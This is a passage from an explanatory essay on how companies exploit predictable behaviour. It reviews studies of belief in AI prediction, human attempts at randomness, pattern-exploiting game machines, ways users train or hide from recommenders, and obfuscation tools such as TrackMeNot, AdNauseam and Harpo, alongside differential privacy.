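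The accounts diverge if the company sends the same offer to every customer at half past eleven. The company then needs no data about the woman, because most people are tired by that hour. Susser and colleagues could still object, since their definition covers weaknesses that people share. Rubel and colleagues could object too, if nobody could hold the company to account or if the offer clouded her judgment. Hildebrandt's argument is much weaker here, because the company hasn't described her. For Yeung, the offer would be closer to a speed hump.

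### When personalization helps

A company could also use what it knows about the woman to make her more autonomous. Danaher imagines Netflix presenting ten million films in random order. Few people could choose well from such a list, although experimental results conflict on how much having too many options hampers choice. A filter that reflects a person's tastes removes films they would never want and leaves them time to think about the rest.

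Whether personalization helps depends on which preferences it serves. Philosophers distinguish *lower-order* preferences, such as wanting another episode, from *higher-order* ones, preferences about which desires to act on. The woman may want another episode and also want to be someone who is asleep by midnight. Software trained on her viewing will learn mostly about the first preference. Danaher therefore suggests that regulators might encourage tools that act on users' stated preferences and discourage tools that act on predicted ones.

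That seems too simple as a general rule, because a prediction can serve a stated preference. Suppose the woman asks the app to hold any purchase she makes when tired until the next morning. To do this well, the app has to predict when she is tired, just as the company did to sell her the subscription. While writing the chapter, Danaher chose to use software that blocked other, distracting software, and found it useful.

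Danaher also considers the reply that none of this is new. The Catholic Church once shaped many Europeans' choices throughout the day and throughout their lives, and the influences on a typical European today are more varied. Danaher accepts much of this but thinks speed makes a difference. People can often notice and resist pressure that comes at a human pace, but software can change its approach before they notice the previous one.

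### Believing that an AI has predicted you

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied people who had merely been told that an AI had predicted their choice. They ran four experiments with 1,305 participants, based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle Robert Nozick published in 1969. Participants choose between taking only Box B and taking both Box A and Box B. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that the participant would take both. Participants know that the prediction is already final and that their choice can't change what is in Box B.

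| Participant takes | AI predicted Box B only | AI predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Box B only | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more whether Box B holds $3 or nothing. But a participant who trusts the AI may reason that people who take only Box B usually find $3, while people who take both usually find it empty. If p is the chance that the AI is right, and participants treat their own choice as evidence of what it predicted, then taking only Box B is worth 3p dollars on average and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − p), so taking only Box B is worth more when p is above two-thirds. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, and Naito and Shirado do not call it irrational.

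In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people gave up a sure dollar by taking only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined the contents. In the second, with 601 people, 42 to 45 percent took only Box B with the AI and 15.3 percent did with a random generator. Across both experiments, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by an estimated 3.39 (confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70), enough to raise a 20 percent chance to 46 percent. Compared with everyone taking both boxes, these choices lowered average earnings by 10.7 percent if the AI always predicted Box B alone, and by 42.9 percent if it always predicted both.

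Some participants in the second experiment first talked to a chatbot, which asked personal questions, described their personality and then told them it knew what they would do next. They were no more likely to give up the dollar than people who had only read that an AI had made a prediction.

In the third experiment, 303 people considered hypothetical situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to hire a job seeker, based on a prediction of whether the job seeker will interview elsewhere. Turning down another interview can no longer affect the decision, but some people would do it anyway. Across the situations, people made this kind of sacrifice in 10.6 percent of cases when nobody had made a prediction and 26.7 percent when an AI had. The rate was 36.6 percent when a human expert had made the prediction, so people's deference to predictions is not specific to AI.

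In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. The share who took only Box B fell over the rounds, but it was still 30.6 percent in the last, twice the 15.3 percent who did so with the random generator in the second experiment. Naito and Shirado conclude that the effect outlasts repeated wrong predictions. The evidence is weaker than for the main result, because the two percentages come from different experiments. Many participants had also seen the AI be right at least once, since it was wrong only in rounds where they took Box B alone.

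The AI's accuracy across both halves of the group rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although the AI made the same predictions throughout. The participants had changed their behavior, but someone who saw only the accuracy figures might have thought the AI was learning.

No AI in these experiments analyzed participants to predict their choices, so how predictable they really were made no difference. They chose differently because they believed that something had predicted them, and a company could encourage that belief by claiming to know its customers. An offer headed "We knew you'd want this" might work on someone the company knows nothing about, although the experiments did not test purchases. The experiments also do not show what would happen if people had seen an AI predict them correctly many times. Naito and Shirado expect a stronger effect in that case, which is plausible.

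How the belief affects people's choices is less clear. People who took only Box B and people who took both gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy, averaging about 62 percent, which is below the two-thirds at which Box B alone becomes the better bet. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how closely they linked their final choice to the one they had expected to make. Some participants may have been confused. Several wrote that they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI expected, but anyone who thought it had predicted both boxes should have expected Box B to be empty. General knowledge of AI did not appear to protect people from giving up the dollar, since those with higher AI literacy were more likely to do so.

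### What a protective measure would have to do

Each explanation of why the late-night offer wrongs the woman implies a different test for a tool, habit or law meant to protect her from it.

| Account | Test for a protective measure |
|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Does it stop the company from exploiting her weak moments, or at least let her see who is trying to influence her, how and why? |
| Domination and quality of agency | Would it still hold if the company turned hostile, and does it leave her acting on desires she endorses? |
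| Overdetermination | Can she see and dispute the company's description of her, and can other descriptions also shape what she sees? |
| Hypernudging | Does it keep working after the system has adjusted to it, without relying on her to read notices? |

A measure can pass one test and fail another. If the company promised to stop timing offers for when people are tired, the hidden influence would end, but the company could resume it next month. A label explaining why the offer came at half past eleven would make the influence visible, but the company could test different labels until it found one that didn't reduce sales. If the woman deleted her viewing history, the company would lose much of its description of her, but it could still send her the offer it sends to everyone.

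Danaher's defense of personalization gives a reason for caution, because keeping the app from learning when she is tired would also disable the overnight delay on purchases that she had asked for. Making her harder to predict would do nothing about the effect Naito and Shirado found, which depends on what she believes. Letting people watch the AI make mistakes might help, but in the five-round experiment it seems to have weakened the effect without removing it.

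## Can people make themselves unpredictable, and does it pay?

If a company profits from a person's habits, the person could try to have fewer of them. The woman with the video app might open it at 9 p.m. one night and 1 a.m. the next, or watch films she wouldn't normally choose. Without help, though, most people are bad at acting at random.

In the usual experiment, researchers ask people to produce a random sequence of digits or coin flips. *Alternation bias*, described in *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation*, is the tendency to switch between heads and tails more often than a coin would. People also tend to choose a number they haven't used for a while, as if it were due. The model in Angelike and Musch's *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation* (2025) includes this tendency, along with how readily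 a person repeats the last number or picks one close to it on the response pad.

A person who calls heads and tails equally often can still be predictable. If they switch from one call to the other 60 percent of the time, a machine that always guesses a switch will be right 60 percent of the time.

How random people's sequences look depends partly on the measure. *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception* found that they departed markedly from chance in how often each short pattern appeared on average, but were very similar to chance sequences under some other comparisons. That similarity is a fair defense of people's intuitions about randomness. It gives less protection against a predictor, which can use whichever measure reveals a pattern.

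Researchers also disagree about what causes these errors. One explanation is that people try to suppress their habits and only partly succeed. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, argue instead that the errors come from a general process for estimating probabilities, in which the mind draws samples close to earlier ones. In their experiments, people made the same errors when the numbers they had to imitate were not equally likely or came from a distribution they had just learned.

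A person's attempts to be random can help identify them. Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021), in *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, collected sequences of 300 digits from 115 people. Given one pair of sequences by the same person and one pair by different people, their method would rate the same-person pair as more alike about 96.5 percent of the time. These personal patterns were stable over a week. Identifying one person among millions would be much harder, but someone who improvises randomness to hide a habit may replace it with another personal pattern.

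### Machines that guess

In the 1950s, engineers built machines to exploit these patterns. David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories made one that played *matching pennies*, a game in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Hagelbarger's paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, presents the machine as a step toward computers that could adapt to the changing needs of telephone customers.

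*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains how the machine worked. It kept track of whether it had won each of the last two rounds and whether it had changed its choice between them, which gave eight possible situations. For each situation, a counter running from −3 to +3 recorded whether repeating or changing its choice would have won more often. If the machine had won the last two times it was in that situation, it followed the counter. If it had won only one of them, it followed the counter with 75% probability, and if it had lost both, it played at random.

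*Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3 percent. A lead of that size over so many plays is very unlikely to be luck. But the lead is small, equivalent to winning about 6.5 cents per dollar staked.

Hagelbarger's colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. It looked for situations in which the opponent had done the same thing twice in a row and bet on a third time. Until it found such a pattern, it chose at random, Shannon wrote in a 1953 memo excerpted in Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023). Hagelbarger's machine could exploit people's habits, but its own play also followed patterns. When engineers connected the two machines for thousands of rounds, Shannon's won about 55 to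 45. Breazu and colleagues repeated the contest in software and got a similar result, an average of 112.8 to 87.2 over ten games of 200 rounds.

Tian and colleagues built a modern version and tested it on 30 volunteers, who each played 150 rounds against it. Their program assumes that a player may expect the opponent to repeat its last move, or may reason one or more steps further. It estimates how wins and losses change the depth of that reasoning. The program beat 27 of the 30 volunteers. In a separate game against the same people, it chose at random, and its average score stayed close to zero.

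People are somewhat predictable in rock-paper-scissors too. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* found, like several earlier studies, that people play rock too often, although *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* notes that results differ between studies. Where the bias exists, it holds across a population, so an opponent could exploit it against a stranger by playing paper slightly more often.

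Language models now detect patterns in this game faster than people do. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used records of 411 people who had each played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs. Each program's moves followed a pattern that a player could work out and exploit. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, both released in 2025, reached a nearly optimal win rate against the simpler programs sooner than people did, though people eventually caught up.

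The researchers also fitted models to the players' behavior. The simplest model that predicted people well counted the opponent's moves, while the one for Gemini also tracked which move tended to follow which. People's moves could be predicted more than one time in three, the rate for random play, partly because people tended to repeat them. The language models did not play against people, so the experiment can't show how often they would win, but they could probably exploit a person's improvised randomness at least as easily as Tian's program did.

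### What a coin does

A coin has no memory, so earlier tosses don't help anyone guess the next one. Suppose a person plays matching pennies against a machine that wins one unit when the choices match and loses one when they differ. The person plays heads with probability p, which is at least one half. A machine that has learned p will play heads every time, so the person's average loss per round is

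p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Someone who plays heads 80 percent of the time loses 0.6 units per round. If a fair coin decides half the rounds, the person plays heads 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65 percent of the time, and the loss falls to 0.3. If the coin decides every round, the loss is zero.

The machine in this example uses only how often the person plays heads. A machine that could also predict when the person would play tails might win every round the person decides, but it would still only break even, on average, on rounds where the person follows the coin.

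Choosing by coin flip protects the player even if the machine knows about the coin. But a player who does this can't exploit the machine's habits, and can expect only to break even.

The player must also accept the result of every toss. Someone who likes heads and allows one new toss whenever the coin lands on tails will play heads 75 percent of the time, and can lose 0.5 units per round. The coin also works only if the machine must choose before seeing the result, and a company can often wait until afterward. If the woman let a random-number generator decide when to open her video app, the company couldn't schedule a notification for ten minutes beforehand, but the app could still show her an offer as soon as she opened it.

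### When randomizing pays

Matching pennies leaves out the fact that people usually care what they choose. A player has no reason to prefer heads to tails, but a viewer may love one film and hate another.

Suppose a person's preferred item is worth 1 to them, a random item is worth 0.2 on average, and a company takes 0.6 from each predictable choice, as the machine did. If the person randomizes half of their choices, they lose an average of 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4 in enjoyment per choice, while the company takes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 less. They end up 0.1 worse off per choice than if they had stayed predictable.

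More generally, if r is the share of choices that the person randomizes, L the loss from exploitation on each predictable choice, v the value of the preferred item and w the average value of a random one, then

net gain = r × (L − (v − w))

Randomizing is worthwhile when L is larger than v − w, that is, when exploitation does more harm than getting something other than one's first choice. In the example, a random item would have to be worth more than 0.4. The share r changes the size of the gain or loss but not its direction, so if randomizing half of one's choices isn't worthwhile, randomizing a tenth isn't either.

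A person can lose less enjoyment by tossing the coin only between things they like about equally. If the second film is worth 0.9 and the coin picks it half the time, each toss reduces enjoyment by only 0.05 on average. But a company that earns the same amount from both films may gain little from predicting the choice. And if a company exploits only one predictable choice in ten, the average L falls from 0.6 to 0.06, so randomizing is worthwhile only when the options are nearly equal.

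The formula assumes that the company keeps exploiting what remains of the habit. If modeling this person cost the company 0.4 per choice, it would give up once randomizing had reduced its takings to 0.3. The person would then save the full 0.6 at a cost of 0.4. This could matter when a human fraudster has to study each victim, but it is less plausible for a recommender, where modeling one more user costs very little.

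The formula also leaves out the benefits of being predictable. Predictions help a viewer when they bring her films she likes, and she loses that benefit if she randomizes. The loss is greatest for people with unusual tastes. In the earlier example of documentaries and thrillers, if the service could learn nothing from a documentary lover's choices, it would recommend thrillers to her, as it does to the majority.

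### Max Hawkins's random life

Max Hawkins, a former Google engineer, made the best-known attempt to live this way, which he described to the American broadcaster NPR in 2017. He had come to feel trapped by his comfortable routine in San Francisco, so he wrote an app that ordered a car to take him somewhere in the city without telling him where. Another app picked public events from Facebook, and he went to gatherings of people he would never otherwise have met. He later left his job and spent more than two years living in cities that software chose for him.

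The places he went and the company he kept changed, and a model trained on his old routine would have been little help in predicting his next city. But he still needed somewhere to sleep and a way to get there, and an airline or a landlord could predict that without knowing anything about him. He was also hardly less legible than before, because he drew his events from what people had listed on Facebook and took rides through a car service that needed to know where he was going.

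This is one man's account, and nobody seems to have measured how predictable he was before and after, or whether companies had less influence over him. He also did it for a reason other than avoiding exploitation. Someone bored with their first choices may get more out of a random event than their usual one, so randomizing can benefit them even if no company is taking advantage of them. Someone who has to keep a job or pick up a child from school would lose more than they gained.

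### Training a recommender and hiding from it

Many people already adjust their behavior with a recommender in mind. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. The analysis covered 657 people, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the software would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The songs were random for everyone, so any difference in behavior came from what people believed about the software.

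Participants who thought that ratings mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought that listening time mattered. A third group, which received no such information, fell in between. The instructions about listening time didn't mention ratings, yet people who received them rated fewer songs than the third group did. This suggests that people normally press "like" partly to inform the software, and do so less when they think it doesn't use their ratings.

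The researchers also told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. On average, these people rated 3.6 more songs and skipped 3.0 more within five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the software more about their tastes. Because the songs were random, the experiment can't show whether such efforts lead to better recommendations.

Afterwards, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it. About 47 percent clearly described doing so on the services they used. This figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers, and its totals varied a lot across ten runs. Some people had ignored songs they liked because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones. One had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated to hear more punk.

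These people are *training* the system by sending it signals, sometimes false ones, so that it will serve them better. *Hiding* means trying to stop the system from learning something. One useful way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the person would be pleased if the company's predictions about them improved. The Blink-182 listener would be pleased, but someone who uses a private browsing window to look up an embarrassing illness would not.

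One participant, trying to be "purposefully unpredictable", clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, and left unwanted videos playing in an empty room. They then opened their subscriptions to watch what they really wanted. This requires less sacrifice than Hawkins's method, because it randomizes the signals without randomizing what the person watches. It still takes time, which is one reason people have written software to produce false signals automatically. The tactic may also fail if the company gives more weight to videos a person deliberately opens than to ones that play in an empty room.

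People seem to train apps much more often than they hide from them. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of Chinese apps. Of these, 23 had tried to make their feeds more relevant and 18 more varied, but only two had acted to protect their privacy. To get more variety, people often searched for a new subject, which gives the company more data about them. One user talked about certain subjects out loud, hoping that the app was listening.

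Three of the 34 people interviewed had switched personalization off, for privacy or to avoid becoming addicted. They included both of the people concerned about privacy, one of whom didn't know whether it had worked. All three eventually switched it back on because the feed was so much less relevant without it. They had in effect done the calculation above with their own values, and found that they lost more than they gained by being hard to predict. Most of those interviewed were between 18 and 25, and the sample is too small to estimate how common any of this is.

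Training a feed can also fail. One user who had lost interest in an anime series kept getting posts about it even after searching for a different series. If a feed is that slow to reflect a real change of taste, a burst of random clicks may also affect it for some time.

### What a randomizing user escapes

The program that steered people toward one of two squares would have failed against anyone who chose by flipping a coin. That person would have picked the target square half the time whatever the program did, and would have collected 25 of the 50 rewards on average, about as many as the people who were steered. Choosing at random doesn't reduce rewards in this task because the squares are alike.

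Someone who flipped a coin to decide whether to press the space bar in the task with the shapes would make about 175 errors in 350 trials, compared with 11.7 for people facing the adversary. Choosing at random would also work badly in the trust game. An investor who sent random amounts couldn't be lured by generous early repayments, but a selfish partner would have no reason to repay anything, because repayments would no longer affect what the investor sent. The investor would do better to watch the repayments and stop sending money if repayments fell.

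Outside the laboratory, randomizing works best against harms that depend on a person's own history, such as personalized prices. For example, a shop might charge a regular customer $10 for her weekly bag of coffee because it knows she would pay that much. If she flipped a coin each week and bought a bag only on heads, the shop might mistake her for an occasional customer and charge $8. She would get half as much coffee but gain $2 on each bag, whereas at $10 she gained nothing. Paying cash without a loyalty card might protect her just as well and let her have coffee every week.

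The gambler in the English case had less to gain from being unpredictable. Betting at random hours would have hidden his favorite time of day, but the company classed him as a high-value customer and would still have had his total losses in its records. If he had flipped a coin to decide whether to bet at all, he would probably have lost less money because he bet less often, not because he was harder to predict.

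Many of the other effects would hardly change for someone who made their own data useless, because that person would still resemble other people in most of the ways these systems exploit. The companion app's parting hint, the order of search results and default settings influence people a company knows nothing about, and most of a chatbot's persuasiveness doesn't depend on a profile either. Even the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested owed most of their accuracy to what people have in common.

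A fixed rule may protect people from such effects better than flipping a coin. If the woman with the video app always put her phone in another room at half past eleven, she would be even easier to predict. But the company couldn't show her an offer at midnight, however well the offer had worked in tests on other tired people.

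## Do obfuscation tools prevent profiling?

The participant who clicked "like" on videos they disliked was producing false data by hand. Free programs can do this automatically, so people can keep their habits while companies receive a distorted record of them. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum made the best-known case for the idea in a 2015 book. According to *Obfuscation* (Powles, 2015), an article about the book, they define obfuscation as adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance and so "buy time, gain cover, and hide in a crowd of signals".

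Howe and Nissenbaum's case for obfuscation in *Engineering Privacy and Protest* starts from how little choice people have about being tracked. They point out that someone who dislikes being tracked by a search engine can switch to one that doesn't track, but avoiding advertising trackers might mean giving up the web. People can use obfuscation without the company's permission or any change to its software.

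In the Second World War, bomber crews dropped strips of foil that filled enemy radar screens with false echoes. Radar operators could learn to tell foil from aircraft, but a crew needed cover for only a few minutes. Someone using an obfuscation tool to hide a habit, such as watching videos at eleven every night, needs cover for years, which gives a profiling system much more time to learn to separate real activity from false signals.

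People also want different things from these tools. One person wants to hide a single fact, such as a pregnancy. Another wants companies to be less sure what they are like overall. Others mainly want to change what they see, for example to get rid of gambling ads. A tool can help with one of these goals and be useless for the others, and how well it works depends heavily on who is doing the profiling.

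### TrackMeNot and false searches

TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Howe and Nissenbaum introduced in 2006, sends false searches to a search engine between the user's real ones. The adversary is the search engine, which receives every query and may have years of earlier queries.

Peddinti and Saxena examined TrackMeNot's code in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*. The program starts with a list of phrases from news feeds and popular searches. It picks one at random, sometimes shortens it or adds quotation marks, and submits it as a search. It may then follow one of the results, avoiding ads, as a person might. It also takes new phrases from results pages, including those for the user's real searches, so its false searches should drift toward the user's interests over time.

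Peddinti and Saxena tested whether TrackMeNot's false searches hide real ones, using the searches of 60 people from three months of logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They replayed each person's last month of searches in a browser running TrackMeNot, then used standard machine-learning software to separate the real searches from the false ones. They trained the software on the person's searches from the first two months and on 42,334 false searches from a separate copy of TrackMeNot, both of which a search engine could easily obtain.

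On average, the software correctly identified 48.88 percent of the real searches and misclassified 0.02 percent of the false ones as real. If a person made 100 real searches and TrackMeNot added 10,000 false ones, the software would pick out about 49 real searches and 2 false ones. About 96 percent of the searches it picked out would therefore be real. Half of a person's searches is usually enough to build a profile. The share of real searches identified varied widely, from under 10 percent for some people to 100 percent for others.

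The attack depended on the person's own past searches. When Peddinti and Saxena trained the software on someone else's searches, it failed to recognize any real search by the three people they tested. People return to the same subjects, and this regularity exposed their real searches only to a search engine that already had a record of it. Someone who had used TrackMeNot from their first search might have been much better hidden.

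In a test with one user, sending more false searches did not help hide the real ones. The most consistent detection method found 56.25 percent of the real searches whether TrackMeNot sent 30 false ones an hour or 600.

The experiment may have made the attack look somewhat easier than it was. The real searches were several years older than the news feeds that supplied the false ones, and the browsers ran for a month without a restart, which limited how often TrackMeNot refreshed its list. But a search engine could use far more than two months of history, and machine learning has improved a great deal since the experiment.

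A later test, *Evaluation of a Query-Obfuscation Mechanism for the Privacy Protection of User Profiles* (Estrada-Jiménez, Rodríguez and colleagues), found that TrackMeNot considerably improved privacy against identification attacks, which try to single a person out. It did not protect people enough against classification attacks, which sort them into groups with similar interests. This sorting is usually all a company needs for advertising. Balsa (2019), in *Chaff-based profile obfuscation*, found systematic design flaws in several tools that hide real searches among false ones, so the problems are not limited to TrackMeNot.

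### AdNauseam and false clicks

AdNauseam, released in 2014, applies the same idea to advertising. It hides ads and clicks on them in the background, so that advertising networks record an interest in everything. Users can set the share of ads it clicks, from none to all. By default, it neither hides nor clicks ads on sites that commit to not tracking people. It also blocks many invisible trackers and keeps a gallery of the ads it has found, which shows users how advertisers have classified them.

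In their own evaluation, Howe and Nissenbaum compared AdNauseam with other ad blockers. A browser with AdNauseam contacted fewer outside companies and loaded pages faster than one with no blocker or with Adblock Plus, but did less well than one with uBlock Origin, whose code AdNauseam builds on. This is evidence that AdNauseam works as an ad blocker, but it doesn't establish that the false clicks change anyone's profile. Howe and Nissenbaum leave that question to future work.

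Howe and Nissenbaum also explain why AdNauseam's effectiveness is hard to test. With the default settings, users see ads only on sites that don't track, so trackers record no real clicks for the false ones to hide. If users do see and click other ads, the outcome depends on how many false clicks AdNauseam adds. An advertising network can easily spot a person who clicks on everything and may then discard all their clicks. Howe and Nissenbaum count that as some protection, since the network no longer learns from the person's clicks. The network could still learn from other data the blocker misses.

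An ad network could also detect the false clicks from the way AdNauseam makes them. To protect users from malicious ads, AdNauseam sends the request that a click would send but does not run any code that comes back. A network could therefore put the real link inside that code and ignore any click after which the code doesn't run.

In January 2017, Google removed AdNauseam from the Chrome store and blocked people from installing it by hand. Users lost access to their saved data without warning, though the extension remained available for Firefox. Howe and Nissenbaum had distributed about 50,000 copies in the previous six months, most of them through the Chrome store. Google said AdNauseam broke its rule that an extension must have a single clear purpose. Howe and Nissenbaum reply that resisting surveillance is a single purpose, and that other blockers combine the same functions. Whatever Google's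 reason, AdNauseam failed the test that follows from the idea of domination, because its protection on Chrome did not hold once a powerful company objected.

The best-known test of AdNauseam's false clicks appeared in MIT Technology Review in 2021. According to InsideHook's *How to Confuse Google’s Ad Network and Reclaim Some Data Privacy*, Nissenbaum and the media scholar Lee McGuigan found that the tool worked most of the time, and a larger experiment found that Google's defenses were not sensitive to its style of clicking. In the test, Google charged an advertiser's account for false clicks and credited the website that displayed the ads. One of AdNauseam's creators took part, so the test was not fully independent. It also measured billing, which doesn't show whether the clicks changed Google's profile of the user.

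### Harpo and the choice of false visits

In *Harpo*, Zhang, Psounis and colleagues (2022) measured profiles. Their program, also called Harpo, opens extra web pages in the background while a person browses. It is designed to counter a third-party tracker that follows a browser from site to site to sell advertising, without knowing the person's name.

Harpo chooses its false visits with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues first trained models to imitate a real profiler and real advertisers, because they could not query the real ones often enough. They then rewarded Harpo for picking pages that, given the person's visits so far, made these models err. Harpo thus targets trackers with the same method that Dezfouli and colleagues used to steer people toward one of two squares.

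Finally, the researchers tested Harpo on the real systems. The profiler belonged to Oracle, then a large data broker, and assigned people labels such as "travel-europe" or "pets-dogs". Ten advertisers bid to show ads. One in ten page visits was fake. The researchers also compared Harpo with simplified versions of AdNauseam and of TrackThis, a Mozilla tool that opens pages from a fixed list.

| Source of the false visits | False labels, invented users | False labels, real users | Average bid per 1,000 ads, invented users |
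|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | $0.29 |
| AdNauseam | 12.9% | 5.5% | $0.35 |
| TrackThis | 32.7% | 13.0% | $0.26 |
| Random categories of page | 33.1% | 24.2% | $0.49 |
| Random categories, weighted | 31.3% | 19.4% | $0.60 |
| Harpo | 43.2% | 45.1% | $1.82 |

For 100 real users from the AOL logs, Harpo's chosen noise made nearly half of the labels false, almost twice as many as the best method that used random noise.

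But most of the change came from adding labels. On average, a profile of an invented user gained 3.89 false labels and lost 1.33 true ones. These averages and the percentages in the table suggest that a typical profile started with about six labels, lost one and gained four. A label that someone wanted to hide would probably still be in their profile.

The higher bids also count as a success in one sense, because Zhang and colleagues wanted advertisers to misjudge people. An advertiser who bids six times as much for someone with no interest in the product has misjudged them badly. But someone who wanted less attention from companies might not be pleased.

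Harpo's success depended on training it against the right system. The share of high bids from advertisers rose by 43 percentage points when the researchers trained it on advertisers' bids, but by only about 10 when they trained it to mislead Oracle's profiler. Oracle has since closed its advertising business, and users can't easily find out what systems today's trackers use.

A tracker could also look for signs of Harpo. A detector given examples of browsing with and without false visits generally worked better as the share of false visits rose, so adding more of them distorts the profile more but also makes the person easier to detect. At the same level of detectability, Harpo distorted profiles more than the other tools did. AdNauseam and TrackThis had the worst combination of distortion and detectability, perhaps because a stream of visits to ads or to pages from a short list looks unusual.

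Harpo's most important assumption is that the tracker has no clean record of the person from before they installed it. Peddinti and Saxena's attack on TrackMeNot relied on such a record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people could ask companies to delete their old data under privacy laws, so Harpo may depend on those laws to work as intended. Harpo also isn't designed for services where people log in, such as the woman's video app.

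### Why routine defeats noise

The security expert Bruce Schneier is generally skeptical of obfuscation. In *Obfuscation as a Privacy Tool* (Schneier, 2019), he treats it as a problem of signal and noise, and thinks adding random noise does little to hide the signal.

Suppose a company's app asks a phone each night whether its owner watches videos after eleven. The phone tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports the truth. On tails it tosses again and reports yes or no according to the second toss. The report is then true with probability

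0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

and false with probability 0.25, so one report favors the truth by 3 to 1. That leaves real doubt. If the company started with no idea either way, it would still be wrong a quarter of the time.

Now suppose the company collects ten independent reports about the same habit. On average, 7.5 are true and 2.5 are false. Each true report multiplies the odds by 3 and each false one divides them by 3, so the typical odds in favor of the truth are

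3^(7.5 − 2.5) = 3^5 = 243 to 1

After 30 nights, the odds are more than 14 million to 1. The phone lied just as often on the last night as on the first, but its lies went in both directions while the habit stayed the same. The true answer wins a clear majority in only about 92 percent of ten-night runs, but in the others the company can fix the problem by waiting another week.

*Differential privacy*, a mathematical standard for adding noise to data, keeps track of this accumulation. A method meets the standard with parameter ε if, for any two possible versions of a person's data, A and B, and any report,

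P(report | A) ≤ e^ε × P(report | B)

A small ε means a report reveals little. For the phone, the ratio is at most 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Each further report adds its own ε, and the total is called the *privacy budget*. Ten reports bring the total to about 11. In the worst case, where all ten are true, the odds reach 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1.

To make all ten reports together as safe as one was, the phone would need an ε of only 0.11 for each. It would then answer truthfully on about one night in eighteen and toss the second coin on the rest, so each report would be true 52.7 percent of the time. Alternatively, the phone could toss the coins once and repeat the same answer every night, so that later reports reveal nothing new. Google's RAPPOR, a system for collecting statistics from Chrome, used this idea in 2014. Repeating an answer suits a lasting fact better than a log of events,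 because each evening's viewing is a new event.

Even perfect use of the privacy budget leaves patterns across the population visible, by design. If a fraction s of users watch late, a fraction 0.25 + 0.5s will report that they do. When 45 percent of a million phones report late viewing, the company can infer that about 40 percent of their owners actually watch late. It knows little about any one owner, but it can still decide to send everyone an offer at half past eleven.

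Google also built a little noise into Topics, a Chrome feature meant to help replace tracking cookies. Each week, the browser picked a person's five main interests from a list of 469. When an advertiser's code on a website requested topics, the browser returned up to three, one for each of the last three weeks. Each had a 5 percent chance of being random. In a given week, each of the person's true top five therefore had about a 19 percent chance of appearing (0.95/5), and any other topic had about a 0.01 percent chance (0.05/469). A topic that appeared in two different weeks was almost certainly genuine.

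The stable topics could also help websites recognize a person. In 2023, Nikhil Jha and colleagues estimated that two sites comparing the topics they had received could correctly match as many as 15 to 17 percent of users in a group of 1,000. Yohan Beugin and Patrick McDaniel later studied real browsing histories and found that the risk grew with repeated observation. Topics still revealed much less than cookies that track a person across websites. In October 2025, Google announced it would retire the feature, along with most of the project it belonged to, citing low adoption.

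Noise in location data has the same weakness, because it averages out over repeated reports. If a phone shifts each reported position by a random amount, typically 500 meters north or south and 500 meters east or west, a single report hides which street its owner is on. Averaging the reports from 100 nights at home reduces the error to about 50 meters in each direction. The phone can prevent this by always reporting the same false position for home, but anyone watching would still see when the owner goes out.

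### Recommenders that filter out noise

Recommender systems already have to handle false signals that nobody intended, such as those from the evening when Marta's brother used her phone, and engineers have developed filters to remove them. *Understand your Users* (Hawat, Al Jurdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several of these filters. They vote on whether each rating is noise, a machine-learning model classifies the unclear cases, and a last step looks for known patterns, which the paper calls signatures.

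One signature from earlier work, aimed at obfuscation, classifies a user as "opted-out" if more than 50 percent of their activity on the last day is noise. A program that clicked on everything would probably trigger it, but adding one false visit in ten, as in the main Harpo tests, might not. The other filters could still remove the false visits one by one.

A company could stop profiling noisy users, which would be a success for obfuscation, or it could discard the noisy days and go back to an older profile. Hawat and colleagues want cleaner training data to improve recommendations. A filter would help Marta, whose feed filled with motorcycles, but it would also undo the work of someone who had added the motorcycles on purpose.

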